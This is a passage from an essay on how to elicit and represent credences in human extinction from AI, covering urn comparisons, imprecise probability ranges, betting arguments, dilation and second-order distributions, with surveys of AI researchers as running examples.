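With 99 red balls in the urn, for example, someone who gives extinction a 1% chance values the survival prize at 0.99*u* and the urn at about 0.98*u*. Someone who gives it a 99% chance values them at 0.01*u* and 0.0099*u*. Both choose the survival prize, even though their estimates of the risk are almost as far apart as they can be.

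We could pay the urn prize today and the survival prize later, but then the person's answer would depend partly on how much they mind waiting. As with the loans between optimists and pessimists, a 5% credence in extinction would be hard to distinguish from a slightly higher discount rate.

### Asking only which is more likely

The method doesn't need prizes. Staël von Holstein and Matheson's basic question is which of two events the client considers more likely, and they add the $100 or $1,000 prize only because some people find bets easier to think about. For extinction, we can ask whether AI killing all humans within ten years is more likely than drawing a red ball from an urn in which ten of the 100 balls are red. Hubinger's ">10%" fully answers that question. To learn whether he meant 11% or 80%, we would only have to repeat the question with more red balls among the 100.

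Dropping the prize also gives up the link to action, which was Ramsey's reason for using bets. People lose nothing by answering carelessly or insincerely, and even those who answer honestly must rely on introspection. But comparing the risk with a random draw takes less introspection than giving a percentage, much as people can often tell which of two suitcases is heavier without knowing what either weighs. Staël von Holstein and Matheson report that most of their clients had trouble giving probabilities directly, and that many who preferred to do so turned out to have little confidence in their first answers. Their report is weaker evidence than an experiment, because they were practitioners with a method to teach, but they had spent years interviewing people this way.

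Comparing a vague claim with a draw from an urn doesn't make the claim more precise. Staël von Holstein and Matheson suggest testing a question by imagining a clairvoyant who knows the future and checking that she could answer it without asking what it means. "Every human is dead by the end of 2036" passes this test. "Permanent and severe disempowerment", from the ESPAI question, probably fails, since she would need to ask how severe it has to be. Two people who both match that phrase to an urn with five red balls may have different events in mind.

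The method also doesn't guarantee that a person will settle on one number. Someone may be sure that extinction is more likely than drawing a red ball from an urn with two red balls and less likely than drawing one from an urn with 30, but have no idea how it compares with the numbers in between.

### A hundred imagined futures

An interviewer can also replace the balls with futures. The person imagines picking at random from 100 ways the next century might go, and says in how many of them AI has killed everyone. In another version, the person pictures 100 worlds like ours and counts the ones that end in extinction. These questions feel more concrete than an urn, but it is less clear what the person is sampling, because an urn could contain real balls, while only one future will happen.

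If "worlds like ours" means exact copies of the present world, the question is about physical chance. Someone who thinks the present fixes the outcome should answer 0 or 100, even if their credence is 10%.

Less extreme views lead to the same problem. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that nobody can control superhuman AI. If nobody can, 95 of 100 copies of our world would end in extinction, and otherwise only one would. Her credence in extinction is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 1%, or 10.4%. But if we ask how many of the 100 worlds will be destroyed, she could sincerely answer "probably one", because she is 90% sure that AI is controllable, and it is either controllable in all the copies or in none.

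We can fix this by saying that the worlds look like ours to everyone living in them but may differ in facts that nobody knows yet, such as how hard AI is to control. Then she should make AI uncontrollable in ten of the worlds, and about ten in total will end in extinction. But she can only fill the set correctly by using the credences she already has, so the chance of drawing a world that ends in extinction only reflects those credences.

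Filling the set can still be useful, because it makes her think about the other 90 worlds. According to Staël von Holstein and Matheson, people often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can invent a plausible story in which it happens, and a coherent story can outweigh the unlikelihood of several of its steps. A story with five steps, each 70% likely given the ones before, has only a 17% chance of coming true. A reader of detailed AI takeover scenarios may therefore give extinction too many red balls, while a person who can't imagine how software would kill anybody may give it too few, even though it could happen in a way that neither has thought of.

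The comparison can measure both what a researcher believes and how easily scenarios come to her mind, since a credence formed by a poor method is still a belief. It is more useful to test whether her answer lasts. Staël von Holstein and Matheson ask clients to suppose that an extreme outcome has already happened and explain how it came about, then to do the same for the opposite outcome. If a researcher's answer drops from 20 red balls to five after an hour of imagining how things could go well, the 20 mostly reflected which stories she had heard. A percentage typed into a box can depend on those stories too, but the interview gives her a chance to notice.

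### What happened when cancer doctors tried it

*How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 1999) reports an instructive failure from medicine. The team wanted to build a computer model to help choose treatments for cancer of the oesophagus. The first part of the model alone needed about a thousand probabilities. Patient records and published studies couldn't supply them, so the team asked two cancer specialists, who had little or no experience of expressing their knowledge as numbers.

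Lotteries worked badly because the doctors often found them very hard to imagine, as they involved rare or unethical situations, and because each one took so long that using thousands of them was not feasible. The team also asked the doctors to imagine 100 patients with a particular kind of tumour and estimate how many would have some further feature. But this cancer is rare in the Netherlands, and the doctors found it difficult or impossible to picture 100 such patients. A plain line marked 0, 0.5 and 1 also failed, because the doctors felt it gave them little guidance and tended to space their marks in a visually pleasing way.

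The team succeeded with a simpler method. They described each case in a sentence or two and asked the doctors how likely the feature was. A vertical scale beside the text showed both numbers and words, including "improbable" near 15%, "uncertain" near 25% and "expected" near 75%. With this method, the doctors gave 150 to 200 probabilities an hour, and the team finished in two months what it had failed to do in over a year. The doctors said they thought in words more when they were less certain, and that the words helped them find a place on the scale.

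Van der Gaag and colleagues didn't get far enough with lotteries to compare their accuracy with that of the faster method. In a first evaluation, the part of the model built from the faster method's rough estimates gave the recorded stage of the cancer as the most likely one in 94 of 155 patients, or 61%. The doctors had also practised on the failed methods first, which may have made the last one easier. Slowness is a smaller problem in an extinction survey, which needs only one or two answers from each person. The complaint about rare and unethical situations applies more directly, because the lottery would offer a prize for human extinction, but asking only which event is more likely removes the prize.

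Research on communicating risk hasn't settled whether counts of cases work better than percentages. Raftery (2014), in *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts*, describes an experiment by Joslyn and Nichols in which people understood a weather forecast better as a probability ("10% chance") than as a frequency ("1 time in 10"), contrary to earlier research. Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, report that people generally find "5%" less risky than "1 in 20", and "1 in 20" less risky than "10 in 200", although all three are equal. Both findings are about how people read someone else's estimate. If the wording affects people's own estimates in the same way, the size of the urn could matter, because ten red balls in 200 might seem more threatening than one in 20.

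### Risks smaller than one ball

In an urn of 100 balls, the smallest chance above zero is 1%. Someone whose credence in extinction is 1 in 100,000 will judge it less likely than drawing a red ball when one ball is red, and more likely than drawing one when none are. Someone whose credence is 1 in 200 will give the same answers, despite thinking the risk is 500 times as large. Representing 1 in 100,000 requires an urn of 100,000 balls with one red, which hardly anybody can picture.

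The wheel suits an even narrower range of probabilities. Staël von Holstein and Matheson recommend it for those between 10% and 90%, because people have trouble comparing very small sectors. The ESPAI median of 5% is below that range. On a wheel 30 centimetres across, a sector for 1 in 100,000 would be about a hundredth of a millimetre wide at the rim. Van der Gaag's scale was also poorly suited to extreme probabilities, though the two doctors never wanted to give any.

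For rare events, Staël von Holstein and Matheson suggest other comparisons, such as tossing a fair coin and getting only heads. The chance of ten heads in a row is about 1 in 1,000, and 1 in 100,000 falls between the chances of 16 and 17 in a row. They also describe a chart of a million squares, 1,000 by 1,000, from which an imaginary device picks one at random. If ten squares are shaded, the chance of picking a shaded one is 1 in 100,000. They claim only that the chart helps people tell one order of magnitude from another.

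Familiar dangers could play the same role. Avital Morris and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments on existential risks, have proposed asking people whether a risk is higher or lower than the risk of being struck by lightning. They warn that people tend to treat tiny probabilities as zero until asked about them, and then overestimate them. The lightning example may itself influence people's answers, since the institute got far lower extinction estimates when it asked for "1 in X" answers and listed such examples.

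Staël von Holstein and Matheson found it generally more effective to break a rare event into steps that are each likely enough to judge on the wheel. For example, three steps that each have a 10% chance, given the ones before, have a combined chance of 1 in 1,000. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends similar trees of conditional events, partly because they make people spell out how the catastrophe would happen. But small errors multiply, so overestimating each of five steps by a fifth makes the result about two and a half times too high. The estimate will be too low if people leave out an entire route to extinction, even if they judge the rest carefully.

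### What AI researchers have been asked

A search found no surveys that used an urn, a wheel or a set of imagined futures to ask AI researchers about extinction. ESPAI asked for a number. According to AI Impacts, everyone who completed the 2023 survey answered two different questions about outcomes similar to extinction. None of the survey's question versions asked people to compare extinction with a random draw.

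*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public about whether AI will have experiences, came a little closer. It told respondents that 0% means certainly not, 50% means equally likely either way and 100% means certain. This may help someone choose between 40% and 60%, but not between 1% and 10%, where many estimates of extinction risk lie. An urn question would be easy to add. A survey could ask randomly assigned groups of researchers to imagine an urn of 100 balls, of which 1, 5, 10 or 30 are red, and say whether drawing a red ball or extinction is more likely. The share choosing extinction in each group would show how many researchers put its probability above 1%, 5%, 10% or 30%, without asking anyone for a percentage.

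When imagined dangers appear in public discussion of AI risk, they are usually meant to make people feel how large a given number is. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-10 chance of ending in catastrophe. A reference lottery is instead used to find the number that matches how likely someone feels an event is. Asking a researcher what chance of catastrophe would stop them boarding wouldn't measure their credence in extinction, because the answer would depend on how much they wanted to make the trip, and most people would refuse to board at 1% too.

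## The case for answering with a range

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. Both asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". The first question gave the cause as too little technical research on AI safety, and the second as AI systems failing to do what the people deploying them intended. The 44 people who replied gave median answers of 20% and 30%, and mean answers of about 30% and 40%. These estimates cover more than extinction, because humanity could survive and still lose most of what its future might have been worth.

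All but one respondent gave a single number for each question. The exception wrote "[0.1, 0.5]" and "[0.1, 0.9]", and apologised for the "conscientious semi-objection". They explained that their credences were "really unstable", so they had given ranges that those credences seemed to stay within in practice. The first range, 10% to 50%, includes 28 of the 43 single numbers that others gave for the same question.

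Some of the people who gave single numbers had the same difficulty. One answered 68% and 63%, then warned that a few more hours of thought, or a different mood, could change the answers by tens of percentage points. Another answered 10% and 50%, but described several ways of looking at the problem that led to very different probabilities, and knew no reliable way to combine them. Defenders of ranges think a single number misrepresents what such people believe, because they have no reason to choose exactly 10% or 68% over other numbers.

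### A committee of probabilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) sets out the usual model of an imprecise credence, which treats one person as a committee. Each member has a complete and coherent set of probabilities, but the members disagree. The philosopher Isaac Levi called the committee a *credal set*. The lower probability of a claim is the smallest that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the largest.

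Suppose the members' probabilities for some claim X run from 10% to 50%. Each member's probabilities for X and not-X add up to 100%, so their probabilities for not-X run from 50% to 90%. In general,

upper(X) = 1 − lower(not-X).

The two endpoints leave out much of what the committee thinks. A researcher might put extinction within ten years at 5% to 30%, and extinction at any date at 10% to 50%. From the ranges alone, we couldn't rule out that she gives 30% to the narrower claim and 10% to the broader one, which would be incoherent. We can rule it out if we know that every committee member gives the broader claim at least as high a probability as the narrower one.

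When new evidence arrives, each member updates separately. Suppose the evidence is twice as likely if X is true as if it is false. The member at 10% had odds of 1 to 9, which become 2 to 9, or 18%. The member at 50% had even odds, which become 2 to 1, or 67%. The range is now 18% to 67%, slightly wider than before. If the evidence were instead 100 times as likely if X is true, the range would narrow to 92% to 99%.

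Evidence never changes a range of 0% to 100%. Starting probabilities of exactly 0% and 100% stay the same, and however strong the evidence is, some others start close enough to those extremes to end up anywhere in between. The statistician Peter Walley, one of the main developers of the theory, accepted this as a consequence of claiming complete ignorance, and noted that somebody who starts with a range just short of 0% to 100% can still learn. So we shouldn't translate Jason Wolfe's "I don't know" about extinction as 0% to 100%, unless no evidence could change Wolfe's mind.

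Someone can also arrive at a range from precise opinions. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that somebody will build superhuman AI this century and a 50% chance that such AI is impossible to control. She has no view on how these claims are connected. People might hold back if they can't control it, or they might build it regardless. The two probabilities add up to 110%, so the probability that both claims are true must be at least 10%, and it can't be more than 50%, the smaller of the two. If she assumes the claims are independent, she can say 30%, but she has no evidence for that. For any two claims with probabilities *a* and *b*, the probability that both are true lies between the larger of 0 and *a* + *b* − 1, and the smaller of *a* and *b*.

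### Two prices instead of one

De Finetti asked for a single price at which a person would either buy or sell a bet, while Walley allowed two. Walley interpreted the lower probability as the highest price at which the person will buy, and the upper probability as the lowest price at which they will sell.

Suppose a contract pays $100 if the US Congress passes a law by the end of 2028 requiring safety tests of AI models. A researcher whose range for this is 10% to 50% will buy the contract at $10 or less, because she then expects at least to break even under every probability in her range. She will sell it at $50 or more for the same reason. At $30, a buyer would expect to lose $20 if the probability is 10% and to gain $20 if it is 50%, so she doesn't have to trade. De Cooman's *Imprecise probabilities* defines the two ends of the range in the same way for any gamble *f*. The lower value is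 the supremum, roughly the highest, of the prices α at which a person would buy *f*, which leaves them with *f* − α. The upper value is the infimum, roughly the lowest, of the prices α at which they would sell it, which leaves them with α − *f*.

Nobody can make a Dutch book against these prices. For a contract that pays $100 if Congress does *not* pass the law, the researcher will pay up to $50 and sell at $90 or more. If she buys this contract and the one that pays if the law passes, she pays at most $60 and is certain to collect $100. If she sells both, she receives at least $140 and owes $100. The Dutch book argument therefore gives people no reason to narrow their two prices to one.

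A gap between someone's buying and selling prices doesn't prove that their credence is imprecise, though. The person with £500 in savings had a credence in rain of exactly 50%, and risk aversion alone produced a gap between their prices. That gap almost disappeared when the stakes were small, whereas a gap caused by an imprecise credence should remain. A person with a credence of exactly 30% might also quote $10 and $50 because they suspect that anyone keen to trade knows something they don't, and small stakes won't remove that suspicion.

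Jon Williamson, who defends precise probabilities, objects that we learn little about what somebody believes when they refuse every bet that isn't clearly in their favour, and that we learn more when they name a single price. Mark Kaplan, who defends ranges, answers that people who are forced to name a number may have no reason to choose it over the numbers close to it.

Kaplan also distinguishes indifference from indecision, which can lead to different behaviour. Suppose the researcher has no preference between buying the contract at $30 and not buying it. If she is indifferent, lowering the price to $29 should persuade her to buy, but if she is undecided, she may remain so.

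Walley's prices, like de Finetti's, don't work for extinction, because nobody could use the payout. Comparing extinction with an imagined draw still works, because it needs no prize. Someone with a range of 10% to 50% thinks extinction is more likely than drawing a red ball from an urn with nine red balls in 100, and less likely than drawing one from an urn with 51, but has no firm view on which is more likely when the urn has 30.

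### What thin evidence can support

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn of 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person bets on a colour and wins a prize if a marble drawn from the urn is that colour.

| The bet wins if the marble is | Probability of winning | Lowest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Blue | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
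| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities can explain both choices. The first implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies that blue is more likely than red, because yellow counts equally towards both bets. But if people have a range of probabilities for blue and judge each bet by its lowest probability of winning, both choices make sense. Ellsberg found the same pattern with two urns, one with equal numbers of red and black balls and one with an unknown mixture. People may prefer to bet on the known urn whichever colour wins.

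These preferences are common in experiments, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites later studies suggesting they are rarer than people usually assume. Al-Najjar and Weinstein offer an explanation that doesn't involve ranges. In ordinary life, someone who offers you a bet on an unknown urn may have filled it to make you lose, and they argue that people carry this suspicion into the laboratory. Either way, Ellsberg's urns show how people choose, and a precise probabilist can call the choices a mistake.

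The philosopher James Joyce argues that ranges are "the proper response to unspecific evidence", not just a human weakness. Suppose you have seen a coin land heads in about half of 100 tosses, and you know nothing about a second coin except that it may be biased. Someone who expresses every belief as a single probability will usually give both coins a 50% chance of landing heads next, even though the first figure rests on a lot of evidence and the second on none. Joyce represents the first belief as exactly 50% and the second as a range from 0% to 100%.

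The second coin at least has two sides that we have no reason to treat differently. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives a harder case before arguing against ranges. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? Neither symmetry nor statistics suggests an answer, and a faster computer wouldn't help. Human extinction from AI seems more like the stranger's bag than either coin, since nobody has a record of past cases or a natural list of equally likely outcomes.

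Giving every possibility equal weight doesn't produce a neutral number because, as Jake Chandler has pointed out, the answer depends on how you describe the possibilities. Suppose all you know about a project is that it will take between one and 100 years. If you spread your belief evenly over the years, the probability that it finishes within ten years is 9%. But you could express the same information as the project's pace, the share of the work that gets done each year, which lies between 1% and 100%. If you spread your belief evenly over the pace, the probability is 91%.

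Defenders of single numbers reply that a credence based on little evidence moves more easily when new evidence arrives. Suppose you start out thinking every possible bias of a coin equally plausible. If you have never seen the coin tossed, one head moves your credence in heads on the next toss from 50% to 67%. If you have already seen 50 heads and 50 tails, one more head moves it only to 50.5%. So a single number can reflect the amount of evidence behind it, provided we also know how new evidence would change it.

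The only problem I see with this reply is that an ordinary survey answer doesn't include that information. Someone who types "30%" doesn't indicate whether an afternoon's reading could change it to 10%. Joyce's argument is therefore a good reason to ask for more than a single number. It is a weaker reason to give up the number, because a respondent can also show that the evidence is thin by writing "30%, on very little evidence".

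### Four things "10% to 50%" can mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Levi's distinction between a belief that really is indeterminate and one that its owner can't read accurately. People may also give ranges for other reasons. At least four beliefs could lie behind "10% to 50%":

- **An imprecise credence.** The person has no view about whether the event is more or less likely than a 30% chance, and thinking harder wouldn't produce one.
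- **An interval for an unknown chance.** A doctor may know that a drug works for between 10% and 50% of patients, but still have a credence of exactly 30% that it will work for the next one. Similarly, the researcher who imagined 100 copies of our world could say "1% to 95%" about the chance of extinction while having a credence of 10.4%.
- **Rounding.** The person's credence is near 30%, but they can't read it accurately or don't want to seem more exact than they are.
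- **Drift.** The person would firmly answer 15% on Monday and 45% on Friday, and the range covers both.

An interviewer can usefully follow up by asking whether the event is more likely than drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, 30 of them red. The interviewer should accept "I can't say" as an answer and repeat the question a month later.

| Meaning of "10% to 50%" | Answer today | Answer in a month |
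|---|---|---|
| Imprecise credence | "I can't say", and the same with 29 or 31 red balls | Still "I can't say" |
| Interval for an unknown chance | An answer based on weighing the possible chances | The same, unless they have learned something |
| Rounding | An answer, perhaps after some thought, unless their credence is very close to 30% | The same |
| Drift | A firm answer | Possibly the opposite one |

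Unknown chances and rounding are still hard to tell apart. To separate them, the interviewer can ask what the person would have to find out to move to 10% or to 50%. Someone with an unknown chance in mind can name a fact, such as how hard AI is to control, while someone who rounded has no such fact in mind and just needs to think more carefully about their answer.

The respondent to Bensinger's survey said their ranges covered where their credences went "in practice", which fits drift best. But a person without a settled opinion will also give different numbers on different days if pressed for one each time. Only the option of answering "I can't say" could show whether this respondent had a different firm opinion each time or no firm opinion at all. The person who answered 68% and expected to change by tens of points may have had the same kind of belief and written it down as a single number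 instead of a range.

### Refusing a sure $5

Elga's objection is about how people with ranges should act. He imagines that somebody offers you two bets on a claim, one right after the other. You know in advance that both are coming and that your opinion won't change in between.

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
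| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 |

If your credence in the claim is *p*, you expect to gain 15 − 25*p* dollars from Bet A and 25*p* − 10 dollars from Bet B. Bet A is worth taking if *p* is below 60%, and Bet B if *p* is above 40%, so every precise credence favours at least one of them. Suppose instead that the claim is one that can be settled, such as the one about the AI law, and your range is 10% to 90%, like the survey respondent's second answer. Some members of your committee want Bet A and others don't, so you may refuse it, and you may refuse Bet B for the same reason. You would then gain nothing, when accepting both would have given you $5 for certain. Elga concludes that perfectly rational people don't have ranges.

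Someone whose range is 10% to 50% has to accept Bet A, because every member of the committee expects to gain from it. But Elga points out that a suitable pair of bets exists for any range. For 10% to 50%, Bet A could instead lose $15 if the claim is true and win $10 if it is false, which makes it worth taking if the claim's probability is below 40%. Bet B could win $20 if the claim is true and lose $5 if it is false, which makes it worth taking above 20%. Together, the two bets pay $5 whether or not the claim is true.

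A defender of ranges needs a rule that forbids refusing both bets. One option is to bet as if the probability were the midpoint of the range, so that a range of 10% to 80% leads to the same bets as a credence of 45%. Elga objects that if the evidence is too weak to justify a credence of 45%, it is also too weak to justify paying up to $45 and no more for a $100 contract. Another option is to say that refusing Bet A narrows the range to high probabilities, which makes Bet B attractive. But by that rule, choosing to wear a poncho when you are unsure about rain should make you more confident that it will rain, even though your choice of clothes isn't evidence about the weather. A third option is to plan to take Bet B after refusing Bet A. Elga replies that someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat Bet B differently after refusing Bet A, since Bet B pays the same either way.

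In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga accepts that he dismissed one rule too quickly. People escape his argument if they choose the option with the best worst-case expected value and know that they will keep doing so. Suppose your range is 10% to 90%. If you have taken Bet A, you will add Bet B, because the two together pay $5 for certain, while Bet A alone has a worst-case expected loss of $7.50. If you have refused Bet A, you will refuse Bet B too, because it has the same worst-case expected loss on its own. You can foresee this when you decide on Bet A, so you take it, because taking it leads to $5 and refusing it leads to nothing.

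Other philosophers reject Elga's standard of rationality. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that his assumptions are too strong and that people with ranges can make reasonable sequences of decisions. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler proposes a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle that at least one model with ranges satisfies. Vasco Grilo, who bet €10,000 against Greg Colbourn on AI risk, endorsed Elga's conclusion in a July 2026 forum post, *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. In his view, this conclusion answers one argument that nobody can justify preferring one altruistic action to another, because that argument depends on ranges.

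The pair of bets does show that a range isn't enough to guide a decision. Anyone who uses a range to decide also needs a rule for what to do when the committee disagrees, and philosophers haven't agreed on a rule. This is a serious problem for a government deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction, but much less of one for a survey respondent, who only has to describe an opinion.

### The coin toss that widens a belief

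The philosopher Roger White found a case in which learning something makes a precise belief imprecise. A friend knows whether a vote has passed, but you have no idea, so your credence that it passed ranges from 0% to 100%. The friend paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, then writes the true result on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. Before the toss, your credence in heads is exactly 50%. The coin lands with "passed" facing up.

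With "passed" facing up, the coin has landed heads if the vote passed and tails if it failed. Your credence in heads must therefore equal your credence that the vote passed, which is 0% to 100%. If "failed" had landed facing up, heads would mean that the vote had failed, and your range would be the same. Either way, looking at a fair coin has changed your credence in heads from 50% to a range of 0% to 100%. Philosophers call this *dilation*. The effect is milder if your range for the vote is narrower. If you had put the vote's passing at 10% to 50%, your credence in heads would become 10% to 50% after seeing "passed" and 50% to 90% after seeing "failed".

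White thinks this can't be right. A widely accepted rule, the Reflection Principle, requires your present credence to match the credence you expect to have after learning more. You know before the toss that your range for heads will soon be 0% to 100%, so you should already have that range for a coin you know is fair. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that White's puzzle makes Joyce's account inconsistent with the principle. Defenders of ranges must then either give a good reason to reject the principle or admit that the rational credences in this case are precise.

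Defenders of ranges have a reasonable answer to the first half of White's complaint, that the words on the coin are irrelevant to whether it landed heads. For someone who was sure the vote had passed, seeing "passed" would prove that the coin had landed heads. The words are irrelevant only to a person whose credence in the vote's passing is exactly 50%. If the members of a real committee had different precise opinions about the vote, they would all give heads 50% before the toss and disagree about it afterwards, and none of them would have made a mistake. Each member would also obey the Reflection Principle. One who gave the vote a 10% chance of passing would expect to give heads either 10% or 90%, with equal probability, which averages 50%.

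The committee as a whole still has a practical problem. Suppose you can bet on heads, winning $15 if you are right and losing $10 if you are wrong. Before you look at the coin, the bet is worth $2.50 to you on average. After you look, the worst-case member of the committee expects to lose $10. If you follow the worst-case rule that Elga's argument doesn't refute, you will then refuse the bet, so you should pay up to $2.50 to avoid looking at the coin. Elga mentions this problem in his correction. For a person with precise credences who cares only about the payoffs, free information can never make a decision worse in expectation.

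Dilation shows that a range's width is a poor measure of ignorance, though it doesn't show that every range is irrational. Your range is wider after the toss even though you know more. Conflicting evidence causes a similar problem. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, you have more evidence than someone who has heard from neither, but you may still need a wide range. So when one researcher answers 10% to 50% and another answers 20% to 30%, we can't conclude that the second has better evidence.

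### Why 10% and not 11%?

Defenders of ranges complain that single numbers are too exact, but the same complaint applies to the endpoints of a range. *The Dispositional Account of Credence* asks what could make somebody's credence in a claim precisely 0.356 instead of 0.357. If a person answers 10% to 50%, we can likewise ask what makes the lower endpoint 10% and not 11%. Replacing each endpoint with a range would only create more endpoints that raise the same question, and so on forever.

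One reply is that all models simplify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the choice to a calculation of the tides, which has to include the moon but can leave out Venus. On this view, we should use ranges when the difference between known and unknown odds matters, but not add further layers, which would be harder to use without helping much. De Finetti defended single numbers in a similar way when he called exact probabilities a fruitful fiction. If ranges and single numbers are both useful fictions, the choice between them depends on what we want to do with the answers.

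I think a better reply comes from Walley's view that most such models describe a belief incompletely. Somebody who says "10% to 50%" may only mean that they are confident the probability is at least 10% and at most 50%, without claiming that these are the tightest limits they could give. Hubinger's "more than 10%" works the same way. On this reading, the endpoints don't need to mark an exact boundary in anybody's mind, just as a person can truthfully say that a stranger is between 30 and 50 years old without having decided that 29 is impossible.

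A range is easier to defend than a single number but less informative, since anybody can widen their range to be safe, even to 0% to 100%, which can never be wrong. When people give precise probabilities, we can discourage such hedging by scoring their answers once we know what happened. In 2012 Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved that, for ranges in general, no formula that produces a single-number score can always make an honest answer the uniquely best one. A survey that asks for ranges therefore has to tell people how confident they should be in the limits, or two researchers with the same opinion may answer 10% to 50% and 1% to 90%.

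## The case for a probability distribution over probabilities

Someone who answers "10% to 50%", which is an imprecise credence, hasn't told us whether they find 12% more plausible than 48%. A second-order credence includes this information, because the person lists the probabilities that might be right and gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to 100%. Two researchers could both have the range 10% to 50%, even though one puts nine tenths of the weight on 10% and the other puts nine tenths on 50%.

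Each researcher's distribution can be reduced to a single probability, which is 14% for the first researcher and 46% for the second. Most of the argument about second-order credences is over whether the distribution still matters once we know that probability.

### Why a single bet depends only on the average

Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on be the candidate probabilities of an event E, and let *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on be their weights. In a paper written in 1987, Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, gives the rule that connects them to the person's ordinary credence:

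P(E) = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ.

The credence has to equal the mean of the distribution, because a clever trader could otherwise profit from the difference. Suppose a contract pays $100 if Congress passes the AI testing law, and Mr B thinks the law's chances depend on who becomes chair of a committee next week. Mr B will put the probability at 50% if a supporter of the law gets the job and at 10% if an opponent does. He considers the two equally likely, so his mean is 30%, but he prices the contract at $20 rather than $30.

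Ms A buys the contract from Mr B for $20 and bets him $20 at even odds that the supporter won't become chair. If the supporter becomes chair, Ms A loses the bet but sells the contract back to Mr B at his new price of $50, making $10 overall. If the opponent becomes chair, Ms A wins $20 and sells the contract back for $10, again making $10 overall.

A person with this distribution and a person who just thinks "30%" should therefore accept the same bets on the law. Pearl (2013) makes this point in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, using a coin that might be biased in either direction. If he bet on the next toss, he would have to bet as though the coin were fair.

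### A best guess of 1% and a probability of 10.8%

Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that AI alignment is easy, in which case the risk of extinction is 1%, and a 20% chance that it is hard, in which case the risk is 50%. Her overall probability of extinction is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50%, or 10.8%. Her most likely value and her median are both 1%, because she gives that value an 80% probability.

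She can honestly give 1% as her best guess at the level of risk. But if asked what probability she puts on extinction, she should say 10.8%, even though she is sure the risk is either much lower or much higher. People often explain p(doom) as a "best guess" at the probability of catastrophe, which could mean either figure. The ESPAI question about what probability people "put on" the outcome fits the mean, 10.8%, better.

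A change of mind can also affect one figure much more than the other. The less likely hypothesis, that alignment is hard, contributes 10 of the 10.8 percentage points in her overall probability. If she decided that the risk in the easy case was 0.1% instead of 1%, her best guess would fall tenfold, but her overall probability would only fall to 10.1%. If she halved her probability that alignment is hard, her best guess would stay at 1%, but her overall probability would fall to 5.9%.

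*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites research that found a similar split between two polarised camps of AI experts. The first sees AI as a controllable tool and gives low estimates, while the second sees it as an uncontrollable agent and gives high ones. Someone who leans towards the first camp but takes the second seriously would have a distribution much like our researcher's.

Some people prefer an overall figure closer to the typical case. Commenters on Froolow's *Dissolving AI Risk*, an online essay, discussed taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 2.5% for our researcher. One commenter considered this a good default, with some exceptions, for combining forecasts from equally well-informed people. Another asked whether any meaning of "subjective probability" would support using it to average over possible worlds. If those worlds are one person's own hypotheses, the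 betting argument counts against the geometric mean, because someone who reported 2.5% would set their price too low in the same way as Mr B.

### Where the spread matters

A single number doesn't show how easily new evidence would move it, but the spread of a distribution does. Suppose two engineers each give a new rocket a 10% chance of failing on its next launch, the first on very little evidence and the second on a lot. Statisticians often describe such opinions with a Beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), which has a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). Roughly speaking, *a* and *b* act like the numbers of failures and successes that the person has already seen. After *k* failures in *n* more launches, the mean becomes

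(*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

The first engineer's distribution is Beta(1, 9), with 90% of the weight between about 0.6% and 28%. The second engineer's is Beta(10, 90), with 90% of the weight between about 5% and 15%.

| Probability of | Beta(1, 9) | Beta(10, 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on the next launch | 10% | 10% |
| Failure on both of the next two launches | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| Failure on the next launch, after five successes | 6.7% | 9.5% |
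| Failure on the next launch, after one failure | 18.2% | 10.9% |

Even before any launch, the engineers would price a bet on two failures in a row differently, because the first engineer would take one failure as a sign of a bad design. So only a bet on more than one launch can reveal the spread.

Repeated trials also give the second-order credence a clear meaning. Savage shows in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) that if a person thinks the order of the trials doesn't matter, the weights match their expectations about the long run. The first engineer's 5% weight above 28% means he sees a 5% chance that the rocket would fail in more than 28% of a very long series of launches. Someone who puts all the weight on a single value will learn nothing about later launches from earlier ones.

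### Extinction has no second launch

Extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to revise their estimate. Years of survival also aren't much like successful rocket launches, because the AI systems of 2036 may differ from those of 2026 far more than one rocket differs from the next. So the weights in a probability distribution over probabilities of extinction can't describe a long-run share of failures.

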